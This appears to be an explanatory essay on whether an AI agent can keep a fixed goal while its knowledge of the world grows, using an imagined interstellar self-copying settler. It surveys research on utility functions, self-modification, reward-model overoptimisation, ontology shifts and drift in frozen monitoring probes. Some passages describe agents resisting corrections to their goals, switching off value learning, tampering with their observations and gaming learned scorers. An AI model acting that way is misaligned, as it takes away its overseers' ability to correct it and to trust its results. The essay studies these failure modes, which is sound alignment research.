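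Such a settler has three main parts. The world model predicts what each available action would lead to. The goal component scores those outcomes with a fixed utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The planner then picks the action with the highest expected score:

best action = the *a* that maximises Σ P(*s* | *a*, *h*) × U(*s*)

Here *a* is an action, *h* is everything the settler has done and observed so far, and *s* is a possible outcome. P(*s* | *a*, *h*) is the probability the world model gives to *s* if the settler takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is the outcome's score. Σ sums over all possible outcomes. New observations change *h* and therefore P, but U stays as it was at launch.

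Suppose the makers give the settler 10 points for building a copy of itself and take away 100 if it destroys a biosphere. It can mine either of two moons. Moon A has rich ore, so the copy is certain, but there is a 0.1% chance that the moon has life, which mining would destroy. Mining it has an expected score of 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.9. Moon B is certainly lifeless, but its ore is so poor that the settler has only a 60% chance of finishing the copy. Mining it has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the settler chooses moon A.

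Before digging, the settler detects methane and oxygen seeping from a crack, a mixture that rarely lasts unless something living renews it. It raises its estimate of the chance of life to 30%. Moon A now scores 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20, so the settler goes to moon B. A settler with the same goal that could not update its world model would have mined moon A and killed any life there.

The formula also gives the settler a reason to investigate. If it could survey moon A perfectly before digging, it would have a 99.9% chance of finding no life and scoring 10, and a 0.1% chance of finding life and scoring 6 on moon B instead. The expected score is 9.996, so at the start the survey is worth only about 0.1 points. If the chance of life were 3%, moon A would score 7 without a survey and 9.88 with one, a gain of nearly 3 points. The settler would therefore investigate more as its doubts grew, without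 a separate instruction to be curious.

But nothing the settler observes can correct the point values its makers set. If they should have set the penalty at 10,000 points, moon A should have scored 0 from the start, but the settler couldn't learn that from any reading of the moon.

### Scoring the world instead of the pictures

A settler that judged its success by its camera pictures could get a perfect score by putting a photograph of a finished home in front of the lens. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes a way around this. It starts from an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose its own observations. They argued that many kinds of agent would use the box because their goals are defined by what they observe.

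Hibbard proposes computing the score from the agent's model of the world. For example, Hibbard cannot see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. Watching a film of happy dogs would not change this judgement, because it depends on his belief about his own dogs.

The fixed part of this design is a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy". The agent learns a model of its environment by looking for the program that best explains everything it has done and seen, with a preference for shorter programs. An algorithm then searches the model for something that matches the specification. The agent scores each possible state of that thing and weights the score by the state's probability under the model.

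In Hibbard's example, an agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next value of a true-or-false variable. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. If the agent observes the variable directly, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, averaging 0.875 points per step. If it uses the delusion box, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

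This is one of two worked examples, and Hibbard offers no general proof. The argument weakens in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to look. The specification may also match nothing in the learned model, and then the agent fails or keeps searching. A settler's makers would have to write a specification of "home" that still identifies the right thing after centuries of learning. In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard adds that the utility function an agent actually uses can become inconsistent with its definition, and he proposes agents that model themselves as a way to avoid this.

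### A fixed cost and a learned critic

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a more detailed design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. It has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a learned world model predicts what would follow from a series of actions. A cost module turns each predicted state into a single number for discomfort, and an actor searches for the series of actions that keeps the total low. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the others for each task.

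The cost module consists of an intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and never trained, and a critic, which is trained to predict future intrinsic cost. A settler needs something like a critic because building a copy of itself might take forty years, too long for any planner to simulate in detail. The critic could learn from experience that when a furnace runs too cool in year three, the copy is usually still unfinished in year forty.

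This is roughly the division between means and ends. A critic should not permanently treat a means as an end, because its training compares its predictions with the intrinsic cost that follows. If mining stopped leading to homes, the critic would eventually stop favouring mining. However, it will learn slowly if each result takes forty years to arrive.

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, distinguish the design from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards that follow its actions. In this design the cost function is known in advance, so the agent can work out the cost of a plan without trying it.

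LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the same paper lets the configurator modulate the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. Meta AI lists how to build and train the configurator among the open problems. If the configurator learned to count the biosphere penalty at a tenth of its value, the immutable module would be unchanged, but moon A would score 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 with a 30% chance of life, and the settler would mine it.

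LeCun has since left Meta to build systems along these lines. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to develop world models that predict the consequences of actions and choose the best actions. He doesn't expect human-level results next year.

### Fixed drives and learned goals

The human brain may have a similar division, although the fixed part is not quite a goal. According to Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised January 2026), more than 90% of the brain by volume is a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex. This subsystem's output is useless at first, and it acquires its abilities through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem whose workings are innate.

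The steering part sends reward signals to the learning part. In Byrnes's simplified picture, a human's brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, so two broadly similar learning systems end up doing very different things.

The steering part can't read the concepts that the learning part forms. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because that often means a bird is diving at it. Its genes can't attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nobody can know in advance which neurons will represent the shape. The steering part therefore has its own visual processing. A settler's makers would have the same problem if they tried to wire a fixed goal to the concept of a home in a network that hadn't learned it yet.

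Explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, come from both the fixed drives and the learned world model. So a settler's drives would stay fixed, but the goals it acted on would depend on what it had learned. Two settlers with identical drives could want different things after a few centuries at different stars.

Byrnes thinks any general intelligence probably needs a drive for curiosity early in training. Later the agent could do without it, having learned that information is useful, as it is to the settler surveying moon A. But some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts behind kindness, so a machine could be intelligent without them. To build them in, its makers would first have to work out how they operate. Byrnes also notes that nobody knows how to implement a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants.

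### Would the settler rewrite its own goal?

A settler that can build a copy of itself can presumably also edit its own goal component. Suppose it could change its utility function to award 10 points for every outcome. Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the future.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It expects 10 points with the edit and 9.9 from mining moon A, so it makes the edit and then has no reason to build anything. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't realise that the edit would change its later actions. It expects to go on mining moon A either way, so both options score 9.9 and it may make the edit by accident. A realistic agent uses its current utility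 function and foresees how the edited machine would behave. A machine that is content with everything would probably build no copies, which is worth 0 by the current function, so the agent refuses the edit.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the change and judges the future by its current utility function. The proof for realistic agents goes step by step. If the settler's present way of choosing actions is the best one by its current function, any replacement that would choose worse in some situation it might reach has a lower expected score. The settler won't pick that replacement, so its next version also chooses well, and the same reasoning applies to every later version. It may still change itself in harmless ways, such as computing the same decisions faster.

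Hibbard had already proved a weaker result by assuming that an agent changes itself only for a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption.

The theorem still has several conditions:

- The settler starts with a perfect way of choosing actions.
- It knows which of its actions would change itself, and how.
- Its beliefs about the world and its scores for outcomes do not depend on whether it has modified itself.
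- The guarantee covers only situations that its own choices lead to.

A real settler would meet the first two conditions only approximately, and small errors add up. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misjudging each rewrite badly enough to damage its goal, it would have a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 10,000 rewrites. The theorem also covers only deliberate changes. Everitt and colleagues do not count the gradual adjustments of an ordinary learning algorithm as self-modification, so their result does not rule out the kind of damage that training on maths did to Llama's refusals.

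Even a perfectly realistic settler would resist if its makers found a mistake in its utility function and transmitted a new one, because pursuing the new goal would achieve less of the old one. It would readily accept a better theory of geology from them, though. Makers who want to correct the goal later would need to build a willingness to accept corrections into the goal itself, which is an unsolved problem.

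A realistic settler designed to learn its makers' values over time might also turn off that learning to keep its current values. It might stop exploring if exploration lowered its expected score. The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with its own observations. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that leaves its goal alone but alters the chess program to report wins. Hibbard's proposal addresses that problem, so a settler would need it in addition to the design the theorem covers.

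### Shortcuts that bypass the goal

The planner in the formula considers every possible action, which is impossible in practice. A settler with ten choices a day would have 10³⁰ possible plans for the next thirty days. Every workable design therefore uses learned shortcuts to narrow the search or skip it.

In slides for a physics colloquium, LeCun (2022) includes such a shortcut on purpose. The agent first plans its actions slowly and carefully, then uses those actions to train a fast network that can act without planning or give the planner a good starting point.

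Suppose a settler has mined a thousand lifeless sites, and the best plan was always to dig where the iron was richest. Its fast network learns to do that. On moon A, the settler starts digging at once, without computing the score of −20. Its goal component is undamaged but plays no part in the decision. The settler could run the full planner before any irreversible step, but it would need a reliable way to recognise such steps, which would probably also be learned.

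In this case the shortcut only has a blind spot. It would be worse if the network came to want iron and made its own plans to get it. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal from a training programme for alignment researchers, discusses this danger. Its design has a world model trained only to predict, a separate utility function inferred from a person's values, and a hand-written search over actions that uses learned shortcuts for speed. The proposal warns that any learned shortcuts have an incentive to become "mesa-optimizers", learned parts that search for ways to achieve their own aims. The world model carries a similar risk, since it has to model people and other agents to predict them, and it might itself start to pursue something other than accurate prediction.

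The proposal's creators became more worried as they wrote it. One had thought such hidden aims were a side issue for this kind of design but came to see them as the main problem. According to the proposal, systems trained as a single whole may also be more capable than systems built from separate parts, although separate parts might learn from less data. The makers of a settler may not be in a race, so they could accept some loss of efficiency, as long as the planner could still run a mine.

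### Plans that fool the scorer

In the two-moons example, the utility function is just two numbers, but something still has to decide whether a heap of sintered blocks counts as a finished home. If a neural network does this, it will make mistakes, and the planner will tend to find them because it searches for whatever scores highest.

Byrnes makes this objection to LeCun's design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Suppose people label thousands of video frames according to whether nearby humans look happy or are praising the machine. Engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost module. An AI that kept people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking it for the next dose, might get a very high score. It might also discover that certain textures in a film make the network give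 an abnormally high score, and play that film on a loop.

The critic has the same weakness. An AI that can invent new technology has an enormous range of possible plans, and if the critic scores one strange plan far too highly, the search will probably find it. Hibbard's approach would help with the film, because the settler would score its beliefs about the world rather than what it sees. But a network that scores beliefs can still misjudge unusual ones.

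Random errors in the scorer make the winning plan look better than it is. If the errors and the true quality of the plans follow bell curves with the same spread, a plan that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. The plan is still an improvement, so random errors alone do not make more searching harmful. In experiments, however, real quality often rises for a while and then falls with more searching.

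Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. To avoid paying people for huge numbers of judgements, they treated the scores of one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, and then pushed a language model to do well by the imitations while they tracked the gold score. In one version the language model wrote many answers and the smaller reward model picked the best, which is close to what a planner does with a fixed scorer. The gold score followed

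R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are fitted constants and *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, picking the best of 1,000 answers would land close to the peak, and picking the best of 200 billion would leave the true score no better than picking an answer at random.

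Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more, which is mildly good news for a clever settler.

Newer work finds the same pattern in other training methods. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions earned its reward from rubrics, which are written checklists for grading answers. Its true score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its checklist score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have also found this rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model.

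An imperfect scorer does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so searching harder does no damage. Whether it does damage depends on whether the scorer's errors favour what the search is likely to find.

### Robots that opened the wrong drawer

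*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a settler's situation. It trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a frozen network that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

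On a real robot arm, success rose from 10.8% of trials to 17.5%, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%, which someone tracking only the success rate would have missed.

The usual test of the scorer, which compares a random success with a random failure, would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time in that test, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most failures were clumsy attempts that made no progress, and these were easy to score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scored well above the clumsy attempts, and training replaced many of those attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

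Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that designers can run before any training. A type of mistake will become more common if it scores higher than the behaviour it would replace. They used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and did not increase in the other two. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies.

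They also found a fix, which was to re-render each video with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and score that version instead. The robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer, and the problem nearly disappeared. A settler's makers would have to be careful with this fix, because it would also hide damage to things the goal doesn't mention. If the instruction mentioned only mining and copying, the score would not show that the settler had destroyed the life on moon A.

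The makers could run the test before launch on every situation they can simulate. After launch, the settler will encounter mistakes that no simulation contained, and its scorer will be as fallible as it was at launch. On Earth, engineers can retrain a scorer on fresh human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline, although each round helps less than the one before. A settler has no people nearby to ask. It could limit how hard its planner searches and accept plans that are merely good, but it may need unusual plans at an unfamiliar star. Retraining the scorer on the settler's own experience would change the one part that this design is meant to keep fixed.

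## What happens to a fixed goal when the settler's picture of the world changes?

The settler that found methane on moon A changed its estimate of the chance of life, but not its idea of what life is. Learning can also change the categories a settler thinks in. The planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by its score, so the goal component must score every outcome the world model predicts. If the settler comes to describe the world in terms its makers never used, its goal component can stay unchanged and still be unable to score the outcomes it predicts.

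### Goals written in old terms

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. When an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new terms. Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan, because until then it can't tell which outcomes are good.

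De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms determines temperature, so the agent's programmers define the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The programmers' formula is unchanged, but it refers to things that the agent no longer believes exist.

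When physicists made the same change, they still knew how to heat a room. This may be because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes, people don't define their values at the lowest level of description, so the values can survive a radical change in what people know about that level. A settler's makers could therefore define its goals in everyday terms such as "home" and "warm", but something would still have to connect those terms to whatever the world model contains after centuries of learning.

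### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc works through the problem with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc builds a translation map, φ, which gives the probability that each new square corresponds to each old one. A new square's score is the average of the old squares' scores, weighted by these probabilities. A second map, φ⁻¹, translates from old squares to new ones.

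A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. Take a new square, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of a step, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A computer search looks for the maps that make the total mismatch smallest:

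Σ [D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions of where a step leads, and Σ sums over the steps left and right. A₀ and A₁ are the models' predictions of what the agent will see. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from the first. The maps don't use the labels on the squares, so they depend only on how the two corridors are laid out.

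De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. Different runs got stuck at different answers, and the best of ten gave this map:

| New square | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over to the new model. The new fifth square scores 1 and every other square scores 0, as most people would expect. The wall makes this easy, because in both models the agent can see the right end and stays there if it steps right.

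The middle square translates badly. In the new model, an agent that steps right from there is certain to reach the fourth square. Going through the old model with the published maps instead gives a 36% chance of reaching the fourth square, a 14% chance of still being in the middle, and a 50% chance of having reached the end. The old corridor had no square like the middle one, because each of its squares was at an end or next to one.

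If the goal had been to stand on the second square, a case De Blanc doesn't discuss, the map would give the new second square a score of 1, the middle one 0.503 and the rest 0.

The original goal doesn't determine whether that is right. In the old corridor, the second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, those two descriptions fit different squares. If the makers chose the second square because it was next to something at the left end, the new second square should score 1 and the middle one 0. If they chose it because it was two steps from a door at the right end, the scores should be reversed. The agent already knows the corridor perfectly, so it can't learn the makers' reason by exploring, and they never wrote that reason into the goal. The figure of 0.503 reflects the corridor's symmetry, not how much anyone wants the agent to stand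 in the middle.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, but a settler will build itself new instruments and arms.

### Concepts that carry over

Some concepts are certain to have a good translation. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, which are quantities they infer rather than observe. The paper examines when one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is computable from the other agent's, whatever that variable is.

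The standard example is temperature. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, either of two widely separated portions is enough to work out the temperature, and once it is known, one portion reveals nothing more about the other. If another agent explains the link between the portions with quantities we have never heard of, those quantities must account for everything the portions have in common. That includes the temperature, since either portion reveals it, so the temperature must be computable from the unfamiliar quantities.

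Wentworth and Lorell prove that this guarantee holds for any hidden variable that meets the two conditions, and for no others. If a variable meets the conditions only roughly, the translation is roughly right.

This largely answers the worry about the thermostat, because the old and new physics only have to agree about measurements of the gas. It helps a settler less, because a concept of this kind doesn't exist for every set of observations, and "life" and "finished home" may not qualify. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show where in a neural network to find it.

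### A goal component that reads a changing network

A settler can lose track of its goal without discovering new physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, discusses an imaginary machine built to make as much diamond as possible. It notes that the machine would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of. Ordinary training can change how a neural network represents things.

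Suppose a settler's world model has two internal signals, one that is high when it predicts a finished home and another that is high when it predicts a heap of ore. A frozen goal component awards 10 points times the first signal. Further training could swap the two signals' roles, as long as the world model's later layers changed to match. The model would predict as well as before, so testing its predictions would not reveal the swap. But the goal component would now award points for ore, even though its weights had not changed.

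Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, saw something close to this in small agents that play simple grid-world games. The agents learn a world model and practise in imagined games that it generates. Once an agent had learned one game, Nijjer froze the part that chooses actions and let the world model train on a second game. In three runs, the agent's score on the first game ended at 0, 0 and 0.07, where a competent agent scores about 0.96. In a single run with the world model frozen instead, the agent never learned the second game.

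The frozen part in that experiment chose actions and did not score outcomes. In other runs, Nijjer kept training the part that predicts reward on stored experience from all the games, and it still recognised success in an old game as well as before. So a goal component can adapt to a changing world model if the two train together, but then the goal component is no longer frozen.

Language models give a better idea of how quickly this happens. Engineers often read a model's internal signals with a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up the signals with fixed weights to detect something such as a harmful request. A frozen probe is in much the same position as a frozen goal component. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, froze the probes and then changed the models. Duan scored each probe by how often it ranked a true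 case above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits without further training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports a faster decline in models that were still in training, where probe scores fell almost to the level of guessing within 1,500 further steps.

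In both studies the information was still in the network. Duan and Dingeto each ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a simple map from the new signals back to the old ones. When the new signals were passed through this map, the original probe worked again in all nine of Dingeto's cases and in all 111 of Duan's that needed repair, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of what it had lost or reached 0.70. The map plays the same role for a network as φ does for the corridor. Fitting it requires no labeled examples, but a settler would have to keep its old network.

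Frozen probes can also keep working after a model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared four models with successors trained from them. The direction in the internal signals that separates unsafe requests from safe ones had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the frozen probes' scores on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A 30-degree turn alone would leave about 87% of the separation between the two groups, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

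Tsatsos and Duan disagree less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on a set of requests called XSTest. Duan used the same set for one of four probes, and that probe held up by far the best, with a large loss in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the personal information probe. How long a frozen probe lasts therefore depends a great deal on what it detects, and nobody has tested one for anything like "finished home". Even a probe that lasts can make many mistakes. In another test, Tsatsos's probe flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a planner searching for high scores would tend to find mistakes like that.

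The makers could avoid the drift by letting the goal component read a frozen copy of the original network while the rest of the world model learns. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with a small frozen network that helped score a language model's answers during training. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the small network's output was 0.002 when it read a frozen copy and 0.087 when it read the model in training. The final model trained with the frozen copy also won more comparisons on a standard test, 90.8% against 87.1%. But Chu's frozen copy only had to read ordinary text, which it could already represent, while a settler's would have to represent an unfamiliar chemistry as some mixture of things it had learned by launch.

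Otherwise the goal component has to change along with the world model, either through training on labelled examples from home or through a translation map like Duan's. Any mistake in the update becomes a mistake in the goal. If a map is fitted on situations that both networks represent well, its output in other situations is only a guess, like the 0.503 for the middle square.

If a settler's weights were entirely frozen, its signals would not drift. It could still redescribe the world in its notes, like the settler that decided its own descendants were "the people who come after".

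### The pointers problem

The makers' goals also depend on a model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, an earlier essay, Wentworth argues that people value things as they conceive them. Someone may care whether a stranger they will never meet is happy. Their wish concerns "the stranger's happiness", a hidden variable in their own model of the world, rather than anything they will see or hear. It isn't about molecules either, since people cared about strangers before anyone had heard of molecules. The person also wants the stranger to be happy in fact, and would not be satisfied with a false belief.

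A hidden variable in a person's model of the world seems to refer to something real, and Wentworth's problem is to work out what that is, if anything. Some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and a machine trying to help them would find no ghosts to make happy. More generally, a machine that adopts a person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about.

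Abram Demski (2021) develops the ghost example in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* by imagining people whose whole morality rests on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy, which is why they are honest, work hard and don't murder their relatives. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep the same rules without the old explanation, drop every rule they had justified by ghosts and live for pleasure and beauty, or try to work out which rules they would have come to value anyway. Unlike the settler that chose to systematise its values by reducing four rules to one principle, these people have to revise their values because part of what they cared about never existed. Demski suggests that they might not trust their first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

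Demski also considers a machine that represents depression as a web of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single variable for "depression". People ask it to cure the condition. It must not adopt the goal of convincing them that their depression is gone, which would be one easy way to act on a variable that exists only in their model. Wentworth's idea of translating between the two models as faithfully as possible is close to what Demski wants, but Demski objects that a good translation may not exist. In that case the machine should fail gracefully rather than simply act on the best translation it can find.

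In the corridor, an agent could use the translation's errors as a warning. Averaged over steps left and right, the published maps give the correct next square a probability of about 86% from either end, 64% from the second or fourth square, and 36% from the middle. The agent could therefore flag any goal whose score depends on the middle square. It would then know that its goal had become unclear, but it still wouldn't know what to do.

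### Ways round the crisis

The makers could define the goal over the settler's observations, since a camera produces the same kind of data whatever theory explains the data. De Blanc notes that this avoids the crisis but finds it unsatisfactory, because the makers care about changes in the world, not just in observations of it. Such a goal would also reward the trick with the photograph of a finished home.

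A different approach is to make the settler judge everything in its original terms. Arbital works through this approach for the diamond machine. Suppose its makers know only the physics of 1900 and build it to consider only universes made of classical atoms, so that it can always count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, the machine can't accept them. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum universe and it is seeing the output. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the computer, and nobody can predict what it would do to the real one.

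Hibbard's design avoids this by matching the goal's description to the agent's current model. But Hibbard acknowledges that the match may change as the model does, and that a description might fit several things at once. In the longer corridor, "the second square" would fit two squares, one counted from each end.

The settler could also ask its makers, if it could wait years for an answer. But Arbital notes that "my makers" is itself a category in the settler's goal and could lose its meaning in the same way.

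Finally, the settler could keep several weighted readings of its goal and avoid actions that would be terrible under any plausible one. De Blanc takes a step in this direction by suggesting that an agent spread its belief over many ontologies, each with its own translated goal. But that suggestion addresses uncertainty about which model is true, whereas the agent in the corridor is sure of the model and uncertain only about the goal.

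### A settler told to protect life

Suppose the settler from the two-moons example, which gains 10 points for a copy of itself and loses 100 for destroying a biosphere, reaches another star. The best ore lies under a moon's warm rock flats, which are covered with thin mineral films. The films feed on sulphur compounds seeping from below. They spread, and patches that spread faster replace slower ones. They have no cells, no genes and almost no carbon. The settler has studied them for fifty years and understands their chemistry completely.

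On Earth, everything people called alive had cells, carried genes, used energy to maintain itself and descended from earlier living things, so the makers never had to say which of these mattered. The settler may mine the flats if "life" means cells with genes, but mining would destroy a biosphere if it means anything that spreads, varies and undergoes selection. The makers might also have wanted to protect life because some of it can suffer, or because it is rare and wonderful. The first reason wouldn't protect a film that feels nothing, but the second might.

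Arbital compares such cases to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know all about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. The diamond machine would face a similar question about carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. In each case, redefining the category in terms of its parts is a value judgement, even if it looks technical.

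A settler that keeps several readings can calculate whether to mine. Suppose it puts a total weight *w* on the readings under which the films are alive. Mining the flats then has an expected score of 10 − 100*w*. A lifeless moon with poor ore offers 6, so the settler will spare the films if *w* is more than 4%. If there is no other moon and it would otherwise build nothing, it will spare them if *w* is more than 10%. This caution seems sensible, because the settler can mine the ore later but cannot restore the films once it has destroyed them.

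Setting *w* is a problem because no measurement of the films is evidence about what the makers meant. The methane on moon A, by contrast, raised the chance of life because it was evidence about the moon. The settler would have to get its weights from its makers or from its own judgement, and a planner that wanted the ore would do better with a low *w*.

Caution can also stop the settler from ever building anything. This happens if a reading with a weight of 11% counts every self-sustaining reaction as life, and every source of ore has such reactions. A reading with enormous stakes can have a similar effect at a much lower weight. If one reading treats each of 1,000 patches of film as a separate biosphere, destroying them all loses 100,000 points, and a weight of one in 10,000 on that reading is enough to cancel the value of a copy. The makers could tell the settler to ignore readings whose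 weight falls below some threshold, but then the choice of threshold would determine whether it builds.

Leaving the films alone is a cautious choice only while they can survive on their own. If the moon were cooling and the sulphur running out, the films would die unless the settler used its iron to build heaters, which would leave none for the homes. Depending on how the settler reads its goal, either doing nothing would be a disaster or building heaters would be a waste. The makers might not know which reading is right either, since nobody on Earth has had to decide what they owe to a film of minerals.

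## Are goals separable from knowledge in trained networks?

A settler with a fixed goal and a learning world model is easiest to imagine if engineers build the two as separate parts. But today's most capable AI systems are each trained as a single network, and nobody decides which weights hold the network's goals. If training happened to store a goal in its own set of weights, the makers could freeze those weights and let the rest of the network learn.

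To separate a network's goal from its knowledge, engineers would have to locate the goal and be able to change it without altering the knowledge. Otherwise they could not correct the goal or show that they had really found it. The goal would also have to stay fixed while the rest of the network learned. Researchers have found signals and weights that influence what small networks pursue, but there is much less evidence that anyone has changed a goal and nothing else, or that a goal stays fixed during learning.

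### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. The paper defines an agent as a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and everything seen so far. The goals are chains of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the ore, then the furnace", and can include alternatives. An agent counts as competent if, on every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

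The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a drill bit survives 70% of the holes it drills. An examiner asks the agent to drill 100 holes and to commit, with its first move, to the bit surviving either at most *k* of them or more than *k*. The agent can't influence the bit, so a competent agent commits to whichever outcome is more likely. It picks "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90, and it switches somewhere near 70. The examiner can estimate the bit's survival rate from where the agent switches. Doing this for every action in every situation gives a complete world model.

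If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one, on goals of up to 101 steps, therefore reveals the 70% figure to within about 9 percentage points, or about 3 points if the goals run up to 1,001 steps. An agent that cares only about its next step is an exception, because its choices need not reveal anything about how the world works. This exception doesn't cover a settler, which has to plan over decades, but the proof also assumes a finite world that the agent can see completely and whose rules don't change.

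None of this shows that the agent's goal is stored separately from its knowledge. In the theorem, the goal comes from outside, like an instruction, so the proof doesn't address where an agent would store a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues also stress that they proved only that a world model can be extracted from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would meet their conditions. A world model could be extracted from the table, but no particular part of the table would be that model.

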